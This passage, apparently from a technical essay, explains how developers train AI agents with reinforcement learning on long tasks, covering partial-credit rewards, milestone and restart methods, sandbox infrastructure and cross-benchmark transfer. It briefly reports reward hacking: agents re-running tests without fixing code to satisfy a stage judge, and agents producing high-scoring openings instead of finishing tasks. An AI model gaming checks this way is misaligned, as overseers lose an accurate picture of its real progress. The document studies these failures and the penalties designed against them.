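where C is the number of bits needed to describe the compressed model and m is the number of different training problems. With a description of 1,000 bits and 100,000 problems, the gap is at most about 6 percentage points. With only 1,000 problems, it could be 59 points, which guarantees very little. That is a disadvantage for long tasks, which are expensive to build and therefore few. The guarantee also covers only new problems drawn from the same source as the old ones, so it can't settle whether practice at mathematics helps with leases.

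### Costly or out of reach

Learning from long episodes takes a lot of compute, especially for a model that seldom succeeds, but training on them may still be feasible. Ten thousand episodes of a million tokens each come to 10 billion tokens, a thousandth of the roughly 10 trillion that Ord estimates were used to pretrain GPT-4. Generating a token takes more compute than reading one, but not a thousand times more. Even 5.3 million such episodes, as many as DeepSeek used for its short problems, would come to about half of GPT-4's pretraining tokens.

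The argument is stronger for skills that a model isn't already close to having. The 2026 blog post accepts that reinforcement learning can move a model only a short way, and that no reward of this kind could teach it a language from scratch. Labs therefore rely on mid-training, a further stage of pretraining on examples of the behaviour they want, to raise the pass rate enough for reinforcement learning to start. That works for jobs like software engineering, where examples are easy to collect. There are far fewer complete records of someone running a business well for a year that include the reasons for each decision.

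Much therefore depends on how much of a long-run skill is really long-run. Cotra imagined an agent that has to learn to control a complicated body and also which way to walk, when only walking left for 10,000 steps earns a reward. Learning to walk takes a great many short lessons, while "keep going left" is so simple that it may take only a few long ones. With N short lessons and M long ones, the average length of a lesson is

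(N × 1 + M × 10,000) / (N + M)

steps. A million short lessons and a hundred long ones average about 2 steps. If strategy in business consists largely of simple rules such as keeping cash in reserve, a model could learn most of the job from short tasks and the rest from relatively few long ones.

Cotra also modelled skills of different lengths, from one second to about 32 years, with each length ten times the one before. If 80% of the training data goes to one-second skills, 80% of the remainder to ten-second skills, and so on, the effective horizon is 15 minutes. If the share is 20% instead, the effective horizon is 4.4 years, and training takes about 150,000 times as much compute. The share represents how far short skills carry over to longer ones, so the compute needed for long-run competence depends on how much transfer there is. The compute argument therefore can't show that transfer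 is unnecessary or impossible.

OpenAI's Dota system became very strong with a training horizon of about two minutes, according to Cotra, even though games last about 20 minutes. This is encouraging, but the system won largely through fast, precise fighting, which made up for mediocre strategy over the whole game. Running a business offers fewer chances to make up for a bad strategy with quick reactions.

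Luck further limits what a model can learn from an episode, and the bit counts don't account for this. Suppose a developer doesn't know whether careful stock control raises a shop's chance of a profitable year from 50% to 60% or makes no difference. The result of one year with careful stock control carries nearly one bit of information, but only 0.007 bits of that help show whether stock control matters, and the rest reflects luck. It would take about 140 shop-years to get one bit about stock control. A simulator could run those in an afternoon, and running it may cost much less than running the model. Cotra notes that an agent sometimes needs to act only at the start of an episode, after which the environment can simulate the consequences without it.

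Outside a simulator, time is a bigger constraint than computing power. Ord cites Steve Newman's point that a model would learn very slowly from projects that each take a month and yield a single bit of information. A developer can run a thousand copies of the project at once and get up to a thousand bits a month. But current methods work badly when the attempts come from an outdated version of the model, so each update has to wait for a new batch to finish. DeepSeek's run used 10,400 updates, which would take more than 860 years at one a month. Ten updates, which can be enough for a noticeable gain, would take ten months for projects that last a month and ten years for strategies that take a year to show results.

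## Giving credit for partial progress on long tasks

Nearly all attempts at a hard, long task fail. A developer can try to learn more from these failures instead of running more attempts. A dense reward gives better failures higher scores, so training can proceed before the model ever succeeds, but someone has to decide what makes one failure better than another.

### When every attempt fails

If a model passes a task with probability q on each attempt, the chance that a group of G attempts all fail or all pass is

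qᴳ + (1 − q)ᴳ

GRPO learns nothing from such a group. The table shows how often this happens with eight attempts, and how large a group must be to give some signal at least half the time.

| Chance of passing on each attempt | Silent groups of eight | Attempts needed for a signal half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 7 |
| 5% | 66% | 14 |
| 1% | 92% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 693 |

Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026) note in *Explorer-Zero* that the group has to grow roughly in proportion to 1/q. That may be practical for a competition problem, but hardly for a task that takes an agent hours.

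### Counting the checks passed

The simplest dense reward is the fraction of a task's checks that an attempt passes. Mehta and colleagues used a version of it for the coding agent they trained at Surge AI. Most of their tasks asked the agent to change an existing program. Some tests covered the requested change, and others covered features that already worked. The reward was

R = B × (requested checks passed / all requested checks)

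where B is 1 if every test of the existing features passes and 0 otherwise. An attempt that passes 3 of 12 requested checks scores 0.25. One that passes all 12 but fails one of 100 tests of existing features scores 0.

Suppose four attempts at a task pass 3, 6, 9 and 9 of its 12 checks, and the last one also breaks an existing feature. A pass-or-fail reward would give all four 0. With partial credit, they earn 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0, where the last reward is 0 because of the broken feature. Their advantages are −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 and −1.34, so training makes the third attempt more probable and the fourth less probable, although both passed 9 checks. Without the rule that breaking an existing feature reduces the reward to 0, an agent could earn more by breaking one old feature to add two new ones.

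Many failures on this kind of task are close to success. In one test task with 20 requirements, the untrained agent built nearly the whole feature but defined two functions in the wrong place. It passed 121 of 137 tests, which would score 0.88 under this reward. The median failed attempt on the same benchmark passed 86% of the tests for the requested change. After training, the agent scored 5 to 20 percentage points higher on each of the six benchmarks tested. This gain reflects the choice of tasks as well as the reward, so it doesn't show how much partial credit added.

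A controlled comparison on short programming problems found no lasting benefit from partial credit. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, trained three models with 4 to 7 billion parameters, once with a pass-or-fail reward and once with a reward equal to the fraction of tests passed. In the main experiment, partial credit sped up early learning, but both versions ended with a pass@1 of about 41%. With 16 attempts per problem, the pass-or-fail version solved 57.6% and the partial-credit version 55.6%.

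The fraction of tests a program passed was often a poor guide to how close it was to being right. One problem asked for a grid in which each entry is the product of all the other numbers. One attempt multiplied everything together and then divided by each number in turn, which takes too long on large grids but passed 84% of the tests. Another attempt was closer to a correct solution but scored lower because of a bug. Partial credit therefore reinforced a dead end and discouraged a program that needed only a small repair. Li and colleagues found 318 problems where every attempt failed and the failures included both dead ends and fixable attempts. In 116 of them, the best-scoring dead end beat the best-scoring fixable attempt. The count is approximate because a language model sorted the failures.

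*RefineRL* (2026) tries to push models towards complete solutions by setting the reward to the square of the fraction of tests passed before the first failure. With 12 tests, passing the first adds 0.007 to the reward and passing the last adds 0.16. But squaring never changes which of two failed attempts scores higher, so it can't correct a ranking that favours a dead end.

Partial credit may suit long tasks better because their checks often cover separate pieces of work. An agent that has made 10 of 12 requested changes probably has two left to make, whereas a program built on the wrong algorithm may have to be rewritten from scratch. Neither experiment tests this explanation directly.

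### Rewarding stages and steps

A single score for a whole attempt reinforces its bad steps along with its good ones, even when the score gives partial credit. *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores each stage of the work. The agent first explores the task and writes a plan. A language model then turns the plan into stages, each with conditions that should hold when the stage ends. After the attempt, code checks the conditions where it can, and a language model judges the rest.

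Let α be +1 if the whole attempt succeeds and −1 if it fails, and let β be +1 or −1 for a stage that meets or misses its conditions. Each step in the stage then normally earns

α + 0.5β if the attempt succeeds

α + 0.2β if the attempt fails

A step in a successful attempt receives a reward of 1.5 or 0.5, and a step in a failed attempt receives −0.8 or −1.2, so even the worst stage of a success scores higher than the best stage of a failure. Training compares steps within the same stage across attempts, so it doesn't compare reading a file with testing a repair. It uses the stage rewards only when none of a group's attempts pass or at least 75% do. Otherwise it uses the outcomes alone, because they give a steadier signal.

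In a short experiment, a 9-billion-parameter model started at about 44% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, and reached 56.0% after 30 updates with these rewards. With outcome rewards alone, it improved for about 15 updates and then fell back to roughly its starting score. The difference is large, but the outcome-only run may just have been unstable, and 30 updates is too few to show what outcome rewards could have achieved with better settings.

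Stage rewards also gave the model something new to exploit. If a condition calls for repeated attempts to fix and retest a program, the agent can satisfy the judge by running the same test several times without fixing anything. Wang and colleagues therefore use code to detect empty commands and pointless repetition, and give any such step a reward of −1 or lower. Without this penalty, the score was 49.4% instead of 56.0%, and the agent repeated commands 67% more often than before training. Other step rewards include similar safeguards. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026), which trains agents to operate a computer, gives a bonus for a successful tool call only the first time the agent makes that exact call, and gives none for calls that only read information.

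Some intermediate results need no judge. Xu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning*, use programs to check such things as whether a quoted passage occurs in its source or an equation holds. The total reward is

wE + (1 − w)P

where E is the score for the final answer, P is the score for the intermediate checks, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. Training uses only the final answer for the first 50 updates, then picks w at random for each group. The test was HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 46.8% before training, 57.7% after training on outcomes alone, and 60.2% after training on both.

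Rewarding only the intermediate steps hardly helped. Xu and colleagues scored these steps by comparing the evidence the agent found with the evidence known to be correct, which is about as good a measure of progress as a developer could hope for. The model reached only 47.3% with this reward alone, and 61.4% when they added the outcome reward. An agent can learn to find the right passages and still fail to answer the question. They acknowledge that their tasks were short, and the gap between good steps and a good result could be wider on long ones.

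Designers can also easily reward the wrong steps. Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, trained an agent to handle airline customers. They first set the rewards by intuition: 1 for a required action with the right details, 0.3 for looking something up, and 0.1 for any other change to the airline's records. The agent passed 54% of its tests, compared with 58% before training and 68% after training on outcomes alone. The team attributes about 70% of the 14-point gap between the two training methods to a lower learning rate, so the rewards themselves account for only part of it.

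Even so, the rewards for looking things up were useless, because lookups were equally common in successes and failures across 5,952 attempts. An agent can't help a customer without looking up the booking, but nearly every agent does that, including those that go on to cancel the wrong flight. Modecrua and colleagues then set each reward according to how well the action predicted success. The score rose to 69.5%, with the agent passing 3 more of the 200 test conversations than the one trained on outcomes alone.

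### Tasks that come with milestones

In *Explorer-Zero*, a model creates both the task and its milestones. One copy of the model, the proposer, explores an environment such as a set of simulated phone apps, chooses a task and carries it out. It saves the state of the environment after each subtask and at the end. Another copy, the solver, sees only a description of the task. The solver gets a reward of 1 if it reaches the final state. Otherwise, its reward is the fraction of the saved subtask states it reached, so completing two of three subtasks earns 0.67.

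The proposer also earns a main reward of 1 − |2p − 1|, where p is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. This reward is highest when the solver completes the task half the time. The proposer earns a bonus for each subtask it marks.

When every attempt in a group fails, the group is now silent only if all of them completed the same number of subtasks. The probability of that is

f₀ᴳ + f₁ᴳ + … + f_Kᴳ

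where K is the number of subtasks and fⱼ is the share of failed attempts that completed exactly j of them. If 50% completed none, 30% completed one and 20% completed two, a group of eight failures is silent only 0.4% of the time. If 95% completed none, it is silent at least 66% of the time. Milestones therefore help only if the model can sometimes reach the first one.

Adding subtasks raised success from 65.7% to 84.3% in a simulated household, from 24.7% to 42.9% in simulated science experiments, and from 45.8% to 59.7% on AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated apps. But the comparison changed the tasks as well as the rewards, since the proposer built more structured tasks when it had to mark subtasks. The rewards probably still account for some of the improvement. By the end of training on AppWorld, 22% of the solver's attempts earned no reward, compared with 39% without subtasks. The benefit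 was also largest on the most complicated tasks, where pass-or-fail rewards are least informative.

On AppWorld, the resulting agent came close to the 62.7% scored by an agent trained on human-written tasks. But the proposer can save only states that it has reached itself, so its tasks can't go far beyond what the model can already do or reach by chance. The solver also has to reproduce the final state, at least in the parts the task concerns. This is a fair test of paying a friend back $20, but not of running a shop for a year, because two well-run shops may end the year with different products, staff and prices.

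### Restarting partway through

A developer can also get more training signal from a pass-or-fail reward by starting some attempts in the middle of the task. Nearly every attempt at a hard task fails if it starts from the beginning and succeeds if it starts near the end. Somewhere in between, the result depends on what the model does next, so a group of attempts from that point usually includes both successes and failures and therefore provides a training signal.

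Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Variance-Optimal State Resampling for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, work out where to restart. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that updates are least noisy when training picks each situation s with probability proportional to

d(s) × σ(s)

where d(s) is how often the model reaches the situation and σ(s) is the standard deviation of its reward from there. If the model succeeds from s with probability p, then σ(s) = √(p(1 − p)). This is 0.5 when p is 50% and only 0.1 when p is 1%. As the model improves, the most useful starting points move back towards the beginning of the task. The model thus works up from short tasks to long ones without anyone having to design the sequence, much as other models did with chains of word problems.

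Measuring p at every point would take too many attempts, so the practical version roughly estimates it. It saves points along successful attempts and assumes that the chance of success rises linearly from the task's overall success rate at the start to 100% at the end. For a task that the model completes 2% of the time, the estimate halfway through is 51%.

On BabyAI, a game in which an agent follows instructions in a grid of rooms, restarts raised average success from 30.4% to 47.6% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 42.9% to 49.1% for one with 3 billion. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, success rose from 12.7% to 18.8% for the smaller model and from 21.5% to 25.9% for the larger one. Most of these figures come from single training runs. In three further runs on BabyAI, the smaller model averaged 48.2% with the weighted choice of restart points and 44.0% with a random choice,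 so most of the gain seems to come from restarting rather than from how the restart points are chosen. Restarts also roughly halved the number of tokens the smaller model had to generate.

This method needs a successful attempt to take saved points from, though nobody has to define progress. For mathematics problems that the models almost never solved, the team had to supply DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The method also needs a way to return to a saved point, which is possible in a simulator that can reload a business as it stood in June, but not for the owner of a real business who wants to go back and try a different product line.

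### When a good start becomes the goal

The clearest failure of partial credit comes from another Surge AI project, which Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) describe in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*. They trained an agent on 363 office tasks that involved spreadsheets, calendars and other software and typically took 30 to 40 turns. An early version of the reward scored prefixes, meaning an attempt up to some point. The team dropped it because the agent learned to produce high-scoring prefixes instead of finishing the job.

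Partial credit can lead training to favour an approach that is less likely to finish the task. Suppose an agent can begin a task in two ways, and finishing adds 1 to its reward. The first opening earns 0.5 in partial credit but leads to a finished task only 2% of the time. The second earns 0.3 and leads to a finished task 15% of the time. The average rewards are 0.52 and 0.45, so training favours the first opening. A reward for finishing alone would favour the second, which is over seven times as likely to finish the task.

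The team's final reward scored each attempt once, at the end, by the fraction of criteria it met. An attempt that met fewer than half the criteria received either that fraction or an effort score, whichever was higher. The effort score gave 0.05 for each of the first six tool calls, 0.05 for ending normally and 0.05 for using a variety of tools, up to a total of 0.40. In a trial with four attempts per task, the model completed 16.8% of tasks at least once but earned some reward on 82.7%.

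That second figure overstates how much the model could learn, because GRPO and similar methods need attempts to score differently. If one attempt meets 10% of the criteria, another meets 35%, and both earn full marks for effort, both score 0.40. The reward for effort encourages an agent to keep working, but here it hides the second attempt's greater progress. Because the model so rarely completed a task by itself, the team also had it imitate 3,000 good attempts by a stronger model before reinforcement learning began.

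### Knowing what progress looks like

Partial credit is easiest to design when someone already knows how to do the task. Surge AI's experts could list what a finished program should do, and the airline tasks came with a list of correct actions. In software, an agent that passes more of the tests for separate requirements is usually closer to finishing the task.

Measuring the business-running agent's progress by monthly profit would discourage slow investments such as staff training and reward the agent for cutting maintenance until something breaks. An experienced owner could write a checklist that measures progress better, but the agent would get no credit for a better strategy that the owner had missed, which is also Silver and Sutton's objection to expert ratings.

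A developer could instead use outcomes to learn which early signs predict success. PPO's second network does something like this when it predicts an attempt's final score, and Modecrua and colleagues did it by counting which actions accompanied success. Both approaches need many completed attempts, some good and some bad. Thousands of airline conversations are easy to collect because each takes minutes, but a thousand completed years of business are much harder to collect outside a simulator. If the simulator wrongly treats staff training as a waste of money, the agent will learn that too.

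## How models are trained on tasks that run for hours

Training becomes awkward even when episodes last only hours. DeepSeek's mathematics training needed little more than a model and an answer key. An agent that has to build a whole program also needs a computer to work on, may use tools hundreds of times, and can still be working hours after other attempts at the same task have ended.

Alibaba's *QwenGyre* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of training models on tasks that run for hours. The researchers trained Qwen models to build complete software projects from written specifications. One model, with 122 billion weights, averaged 1.93 hours per attempt.

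### From sandbox to update

Each attempt begins in its own sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can change files and run commands without affecting anything outside. In a shared sandbox, one agent could delete a file that another needed. Alibaba's system uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, as the harness. The model reads the specification, issues a command through the harness, reads the result and continues.

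The training software records every token and its source. When it later updates the model, it masks the instructions and tool results, so the model can read them but the update doesn't make it more or less likely to write them. Without masking, a successful attempt that included a thousand lines of error messages would teach the model to write error messages.

After enough steps, the record of the work outgrows the model's context window. The harness then prompts for a summary and continues from that, a step known as compaction. In *FOCUS* (2026), another system for training long-running agents, the model under training writes these summaries itself. A bad summary can ruin an attempt. If an agent running a simulated business leaves out a promised delivery date, it can't keep the promise later, however good its judgement. Alibaba's system can train the model on its summaries as well as its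 actions, so the final reward can also improve the summaries.

*LexiHorizon* (2026) found that a search agent gave a valid answer 99.88% of the time with a context budget of 128,000 tokens, but only 66.97% of the time with 64,000. With the smaller budget, the agent seems to have learned to stop searching early. More context doesn't always help, though. Kimi K3, which has a million-token window, scored 90.4% on a hard web-search benchmark when it kept everything in context, and 91.2% when it compacted its context at 300,000 tokens.

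When an Alibaba agent finishes or runs out of time, a separate model scores its code using independently written tests. An unfinished project gets a score for the parts that work. About 6% of the smaller model's attempts reached their time limit. If the grader fails, the system tries again with the same saved work. If it never gets a valid grade, it discards the attempt, because a score of zero would penalize the agent for the grader's failure.

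Each task gets 16 attempts, and the software compares their scores much as GRPO does. Compaction and delegation to sub-agents break an attempt into several pieces, which led GLM-5.2's developers to return to PPO. Wang and colleagues keep the group comparison but train on at most five pieces per attempt, starting with the main agent's work. They also average over each attempt, so an attempt with many pieces counts no more than one with few.

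Each update uses 512 attempts across 32 tasks. Over 48 updates, the total is 24,576 attempts and about 47,000 hours of agent work, which would take one agent more than five years.

### Slow attempts and outdated models

Some attempts take much longer than others. *Heddle* (2026) measured a coding agent whose slowest attempt took more than four times as long as the median. In Alibaba's training, the slowest of the 16 attempts at a task took 2.96 hours on average. The group comparison can't begin until every attempt has a score, but if the whole system waited for the slowest attempt, most of its chips would sit idle.

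Most developers therefore update the model with the groups that have finished while other agents keep working. Alibaba's system also moves chips between running agents and updating the model as demand changes. With this arrangement, a larger Qwen model, with 2.4 trillion weights, completed 48 updates in 75 hours. With a fixed division of the same chips, training took 135 hours and reached similar scores.

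*TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) and *MOLT* (2026) describe systems that pause unfinished attempts during a weight update and resume them with the new weights. A later version of the model may therefore write a program that an earlier version planned.

Both methods train the model partly on choices made by an older version of itself. *MOLT* corrects for this by giving each token the weight

wₜ = p_new(t) / p_old(t)

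where p_old is the probability the model gave the token when it wrote it, and p_new is the probability now. A token that has gone from 20% to 30% gets a weight of 1.5. The exact correction for a whole attempt would multiply all these weights together, which quickly gets out of hand. If each of 1,000 tokens had become just 1% more probable, the product would be about 21,000. Separate weights are less exact but much steadier, and Alibaba's system also caps each one at 5.

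The correction seems to matter a great deal. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which training without a correction collapsed once the attempts were too far out of date, while corrected training remained stable. The result held for both a small and a large model and reproduced an earlier published finding. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) found that older attempts also slow the early stages of learning, although its tests used mathematics problems.

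Developers therefore limit how old an attempt can be. In Alibaba's system, the average age, measured in updates, is

φ + (μ − 1) / 2

where μ is the number of updates between releases of new weights to the agents, and φ is how many extra batches of work the system starts in advance. With μ = 3 and φ = 0.5, the average attempt is 1.5 updates old. In a test with these settings, the smaller model received an update about every 80 minutes, although its attempts averaged 116 minutes.

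This overlap saves time, but it can't make very long episodes practical. If attempts can be only one or two updates old, the system can make only a few updates in the time one attempt takes. For month-long projects, that might mean two or three updates a month instead of one.

*Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a way to keep attempts that would otherwise be too old to train on. If enough of an attempt is recent, the method masks the outdated tokens at the start and trains on the rest. This avoids wasting hours of work, but the masked part contains the agent's earliest decisions, whose consequences take longest to appear. An agent trained this way could therefore get better at finishing projects without learning much about how to start them.

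### Crashes and the supply of tasks

Running thousands of agents at once can easily break the software that manages their sandboxes. In one project that Wolfe describes, each round of training started 512 containers, a common type of sandbox, and the load eventually crashed the program that managed them. The team fixed this by spreading the containers across a pool of machines.

*How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* is an account of a technical report from Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models. According to the account, aggressive agents crashed the operating system that their containers shared, so Moonshot moved Kimi K3's agents into sandboxes built as small virtual machines, each with its own operating system. The new system can save a running sandbox in 133 milliseconds and resume it in 49. A sandbox can spend about 98% of its life waiting for the model, so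 pausing it during that time frees the hardware for other sandboxes. The system can also copy a finished sandbox for the grader, whose tests then can't alter the original.

Moonshot created 51.2 million of these sandboxes for K3's training and evaluation, from 1.5 million images, which are templates of a computer's files and software. Every attempt and every copy needs its own sandbox, so this isn't the number of different tasks. Other developers report how many sandboxes they can run at once. *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), from the video company Kuaishou, reports tens of thousands.

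Each task also needs a way to grade it, and hiring experts is expensive. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes training in a mixture of real and synthetic environments. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) automated the preparation of a harder kind of task, in which an agent reads a machine learning paper and reproduces its results. One agent collected papers from major conferences, and another read each paper and its official code and wrote a detailed marking scheme. The system blocked access to the official code during training so that the agent being trained couldn't copy it.

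The automatic grading ranked three models in the same order as human-written marking schemes used with a different judge, but it gave higher scores. GPT-5, for example, got 60.7 instead of 52.3. Three models are too few to show that the grading would stay reliable when an agent trains against it for a long time.

Some developers train several specialist models before producing a single final one. Moonshot trained nine versions of K3, one for each combination of three subject areas and three levels of reasoning effort, then trained a final model to match them on its own attempts. Kuaishou did much the same with five areas of work. This suggests that neither company expected practice in one area to supply all the skills needed in the others, though they may have done it partly for convenience.

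*Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes another way to handle large tasks, in which the model divides the work among sub-agents that run in parallel. This can finish a big job sooner, but it helps least when each step depends on the one before, as in METR's example of repairs that keep exposing new faults.

### Lengthening the episodes in stages

Developers often begin with short episodes and extend them as the model improves. *AgentGym-RL* tested this by limiting the number of turns, where each turn is one action and its result. On a search task, training with a limit of 10 turns often collapsed, with the agent repeating itself and taking useless actions. With a limit of 5, training was stable but the agent stopped improving. Starting with a low limit and raising it in stages gave better results than either fixed limit.

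*Long-MDR* (2026), which raises its turn limit in stages to 75, offers an explanation for starting with a short limit. Early in training, an agent that gets lost on a long task keeps taking poor actions until it runs out of turns. These actions use computing power and teach the agent very little. A short limit cuts them off and concentrates training on decisions that the agent can already improve.

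In *AgentGym-RL*, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the staged method gained an average of 33.65 points across five kinds of environment. Its score on the search tasks rose from 18.8% to 38.2%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 49.5%. These gains include everything the model learned from reinforcement learning, so they overstate the benefit of the staging. The curves for different turn limits are better evidence of that benefit, but they come from a single environment where even the long episodes had only 10 turns.

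A turn limit also differs from the chains of word problems described earlier, where each short task was a complete problem. An agent that needs eight turns to answer a question will always fail if the limit is five. If a developer keeps the limit low for too long, the agent may learn to rush, as the search agent with too little context apparently did.

Liu and colleagues applied the same idea with time limits instead of turn limits. Reproducing a paper could take their agent, KLong, more than 12 hours, and they considered reinforcement learning on the full task infeasible. They stopped attempts after two hours in the first stage, four in the second and six in the third, and graded whatever the agent had produced by then.

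| Stage of training | Score on reproducing papers |
|---|---|
| Basic supervised training | 38.6 |
| After imitating long attempts by Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 55.9 |
| After reinforcement learning with a 2-hour limit | 57.3 |
| With a 4-hour limit | 58.7 |
| With a 6-hour limit | 62.6 |

The last stage brought the largest gain from reinforcement learning, which fits the view that models learn something from longer episodes that they don't learn from shorter ones. But each stage also added training, and Liu and colleagues report no model trained for the same total time with a two-hour limit.

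Imitation accounted for 17 of the 24 points gained. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Researcher* argues against relying on imitation for long tasks, because good demonstrations are hard to collect and become outdated when the tools change. KLong could avoid the difficulty of collecting demonstrations by copying a stronger model, which scored 69.8 on the same tasks, but a company training the strongest model has no stronger model to copy.

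### Hours in training and hours in use

At least two teams have reported using reinforcement learning on episodes that last hours. In February 2026, KLong's attempts ran for up to six hours. By September, Alibaba was training its 2.4-trillion-weight model on tasks where, 61% of the time, the slowest attempt took at least four hours.

The larger Qwen model's pass rate on building software projects rose from 52.5% to 58.5% over its 48 updates, which shows that training on hours-long tasks is practical and can improve an already strong model. The experiment didn't include a model trained with the same computing power on shorter tasks, so it doesn't show that the long episodes were necessary. The longest attempts may also have had less influence than the others, because the system discards attempts that run out of time without a valid grade, and this happened to the slowest attempt on 38% of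 the tasks.

Deployed models already work for much longer than this. Kimi (2026) reports that K3 designed a small computer chip in a single 48-hour run and checked the design in simulation. The agent in *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* worked for ten days, with a person checking in once a day, to reproduce the result about outdated attempts. Neither run is evidence that the model had trained on episodes that long. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* describes how K3's training pauses and resumes long attempts but doesn't say how many hours they last.

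A model can work for longer than its training episodes partly because the harness keeps returning it to a familiar situation. After each compaction, it has a goal, some notes and a next step to choose, however long it has been working. KLong first learned from long demonstrations cut into overlapping pieces, and it was already working for almost nine hours per paper before reinforcement learning began. Reinforcement learning with a two-hour limit then raised its score on these longer runs by 1.4 points. This may be a small case of transfer from shorter episodes to longer ones, but the test covered only 20 papers, so the gain could be noise.

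### When the format breaks but the skill survives

Multi-step training sometimes makes a model useless within a few updates. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen models, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion weights, on 300 questions that each required several tool calls. They rewarded only attempts that got the whole exchange right. The smaller model's average score fell from 3.5% to zero.

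A model has to wrap each tool call in special markers so that the harness can recognise it. During training, these markers became much too probable and began to appear in ordinary sentences. Eventually the model wrote almost nothing except a marker that opens a tool call, followed immediately by the marker that ends its turn.

Hao and colleagues then tested the smaller model on unfamiliar tools. In the format used for training, the original model scored 31.6% and the collapsed one zero. In a different format, the original scored 26.0% and the collapsed one 24.8%. Training had evidently damaged the model's use of one set of markers but left most of its skill with tools intact.

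However, the skill that survived was fairly basic. Both versions scored zero on multi-turn tasks in the second format, so the test can't show whether the training preserved any ability at long tasks. Larger models may also be less fragile.

The most reliable remedy was to alternate reinforcement learning with supervised training on correct solutions to questions the model had always failed. This raised the smaller model's score from 3.5% to 20.0% and the larger model's from 12.5% to 23.3%. But it also tied the skill more closely to one format. In the unfamiliar format, the smaller model's score fell from 26.0% to 8.8%, well below that of the version that had collapsed.

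*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports a milder case. Some questions in a tool-use benchmark require two calls in the same message, and reinforcement learning cut the model's score on one set of these from 69.5% to 0.5%. In 95 of 96 cases examined, the model made the second call on its next turn. Its training environment had always returned a result after each call, so it had learned to make one call at a time. During the same training, its score on a set of multi-turn tasks rose from 34% to 58%.

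A low score after agent training can therefore mean that the model learned a different format from the one the test uses. Similarly, some of the gains from mathematics training may have come from learning the test's format. Large models can also depend on the format they were trained with. Moonshot warns that Kimi K3 can become highly unstable if a harness doesn't return its earlier reasoning to it, because it always had that reasoning during training. Moonshot varied the harness between groups of training tasks, which should make K3's skills less dependent on any one set of tools. Wang and colleagues instead trained Qwen inside a harness that people already use, so that the format would be the same in training and in practice.

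## What training on long agent tasks transfers to

Alibaba's agents got better at building software by practising long software projects. Developers can't build a training environment for every job, so such practice would be more useful if it also helped with other kinds of long task. Surge AI, which trained the coding agent described earlier, ran two experiments on this. One tested whether practice at office work improves software engineering, and the other tested whether practice at ordinary coding tasks helps an agent build whole systems.

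### From office work to software

In August 2026, Mehta and colleagues reported on the Qwen model they had trained on 363 office tasks, none of which involved software engineering. Successful attempts usually used 80,000 to 100,000 tokens. The team compared the trained model with the original on 40 office tasks kept out of training and on five outside benchmarks. The table shows both models' scores, in per cent, with one attempt per task.

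| Test | Type of work | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out office tasks | Same as in training | 10.0 | 27.5 |
| Toolathlon | Long tasks across many software tools | 22.2 | 31.8 |
| τ²-Bench | Customer service | 54.8 | 60.1 |
| BFCL-V4 | Calling software functions correctly | 55.7 | 59.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fixing problems in real software projects | 20.5 | 26.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Hard command-line tasks | 44.9 | 47.7 |

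The two software benchmarks are the best evidence of transfer between subjects. The gain on SWE-Bench Pro was about 42 of 731 tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2, it was only two or three of 89, which could easily be luck.

Toolathlon is closer to the training tasks than the other benchmarks are. Surge modelled its office tasks on Toolathlon and reused some of the benchmark's tools, but kept the benchmark's tasks out of training. In an earlier round of testing, the largest gain on Toolathlon was in office work, from 0% to 16.5%. The reward for effort may explain part of that gain, because it gave credit even for poor work.

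Performance fell when the team continued training for a second and third pass through the same 363 tasks. The team suspects that the agent had begun to learn those particular tasks, and thinks new tasks would help more than repetition.

### From coding tasks to whole systems

In October, Mehta and colleagues trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a model with a trillion weights, on 1,700 programming tasks using only reinforcement learning. In 1,000 of the tasks, the agent had to change an existing program, and in the other 700 it had to produce a specified result at the command line.

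The trained model improved on all six benchmarks it was tested on. The last column of the table gives the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if training had made no difference.

| Benchmark | Solved before | Solved after | Probability by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 439 of 731 | 474 of 731 | 5.9% |
| DeepSWE (new features for existing software) | 30 of 113 | 49 of 113 | 0.8% |
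| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 60 of 89 | 73 of 89 | 2.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 1 of 74 | 8 of 66 | 1.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 0 of 66 | 5 of 66 | 2.9% |
| SWE-Marathon | 1 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 8.9% |

When the team combined the benchmarks, counting the two overlapping versions of Terminal-Bench once, the probability of getting results like these by luck was below 0.1%. Four of the benchmarks came out after Surge had collected its training tasks, so Surge couldn't have copied the tasks from them. The model also improved in two harnesses it had never used in training, so it had learned more than how to use one set of tools and prompts.

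*SWE-Marathon* is the most interesting test because its tasks are much larger than those in training. They include building a C compiler, rewriting the cluster-management system Kubernetes in another programming language, and making a working copy of the chat program Slack. Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) estimate that these tasks would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. Agents get between 2 and 10 hours, depending on the task.

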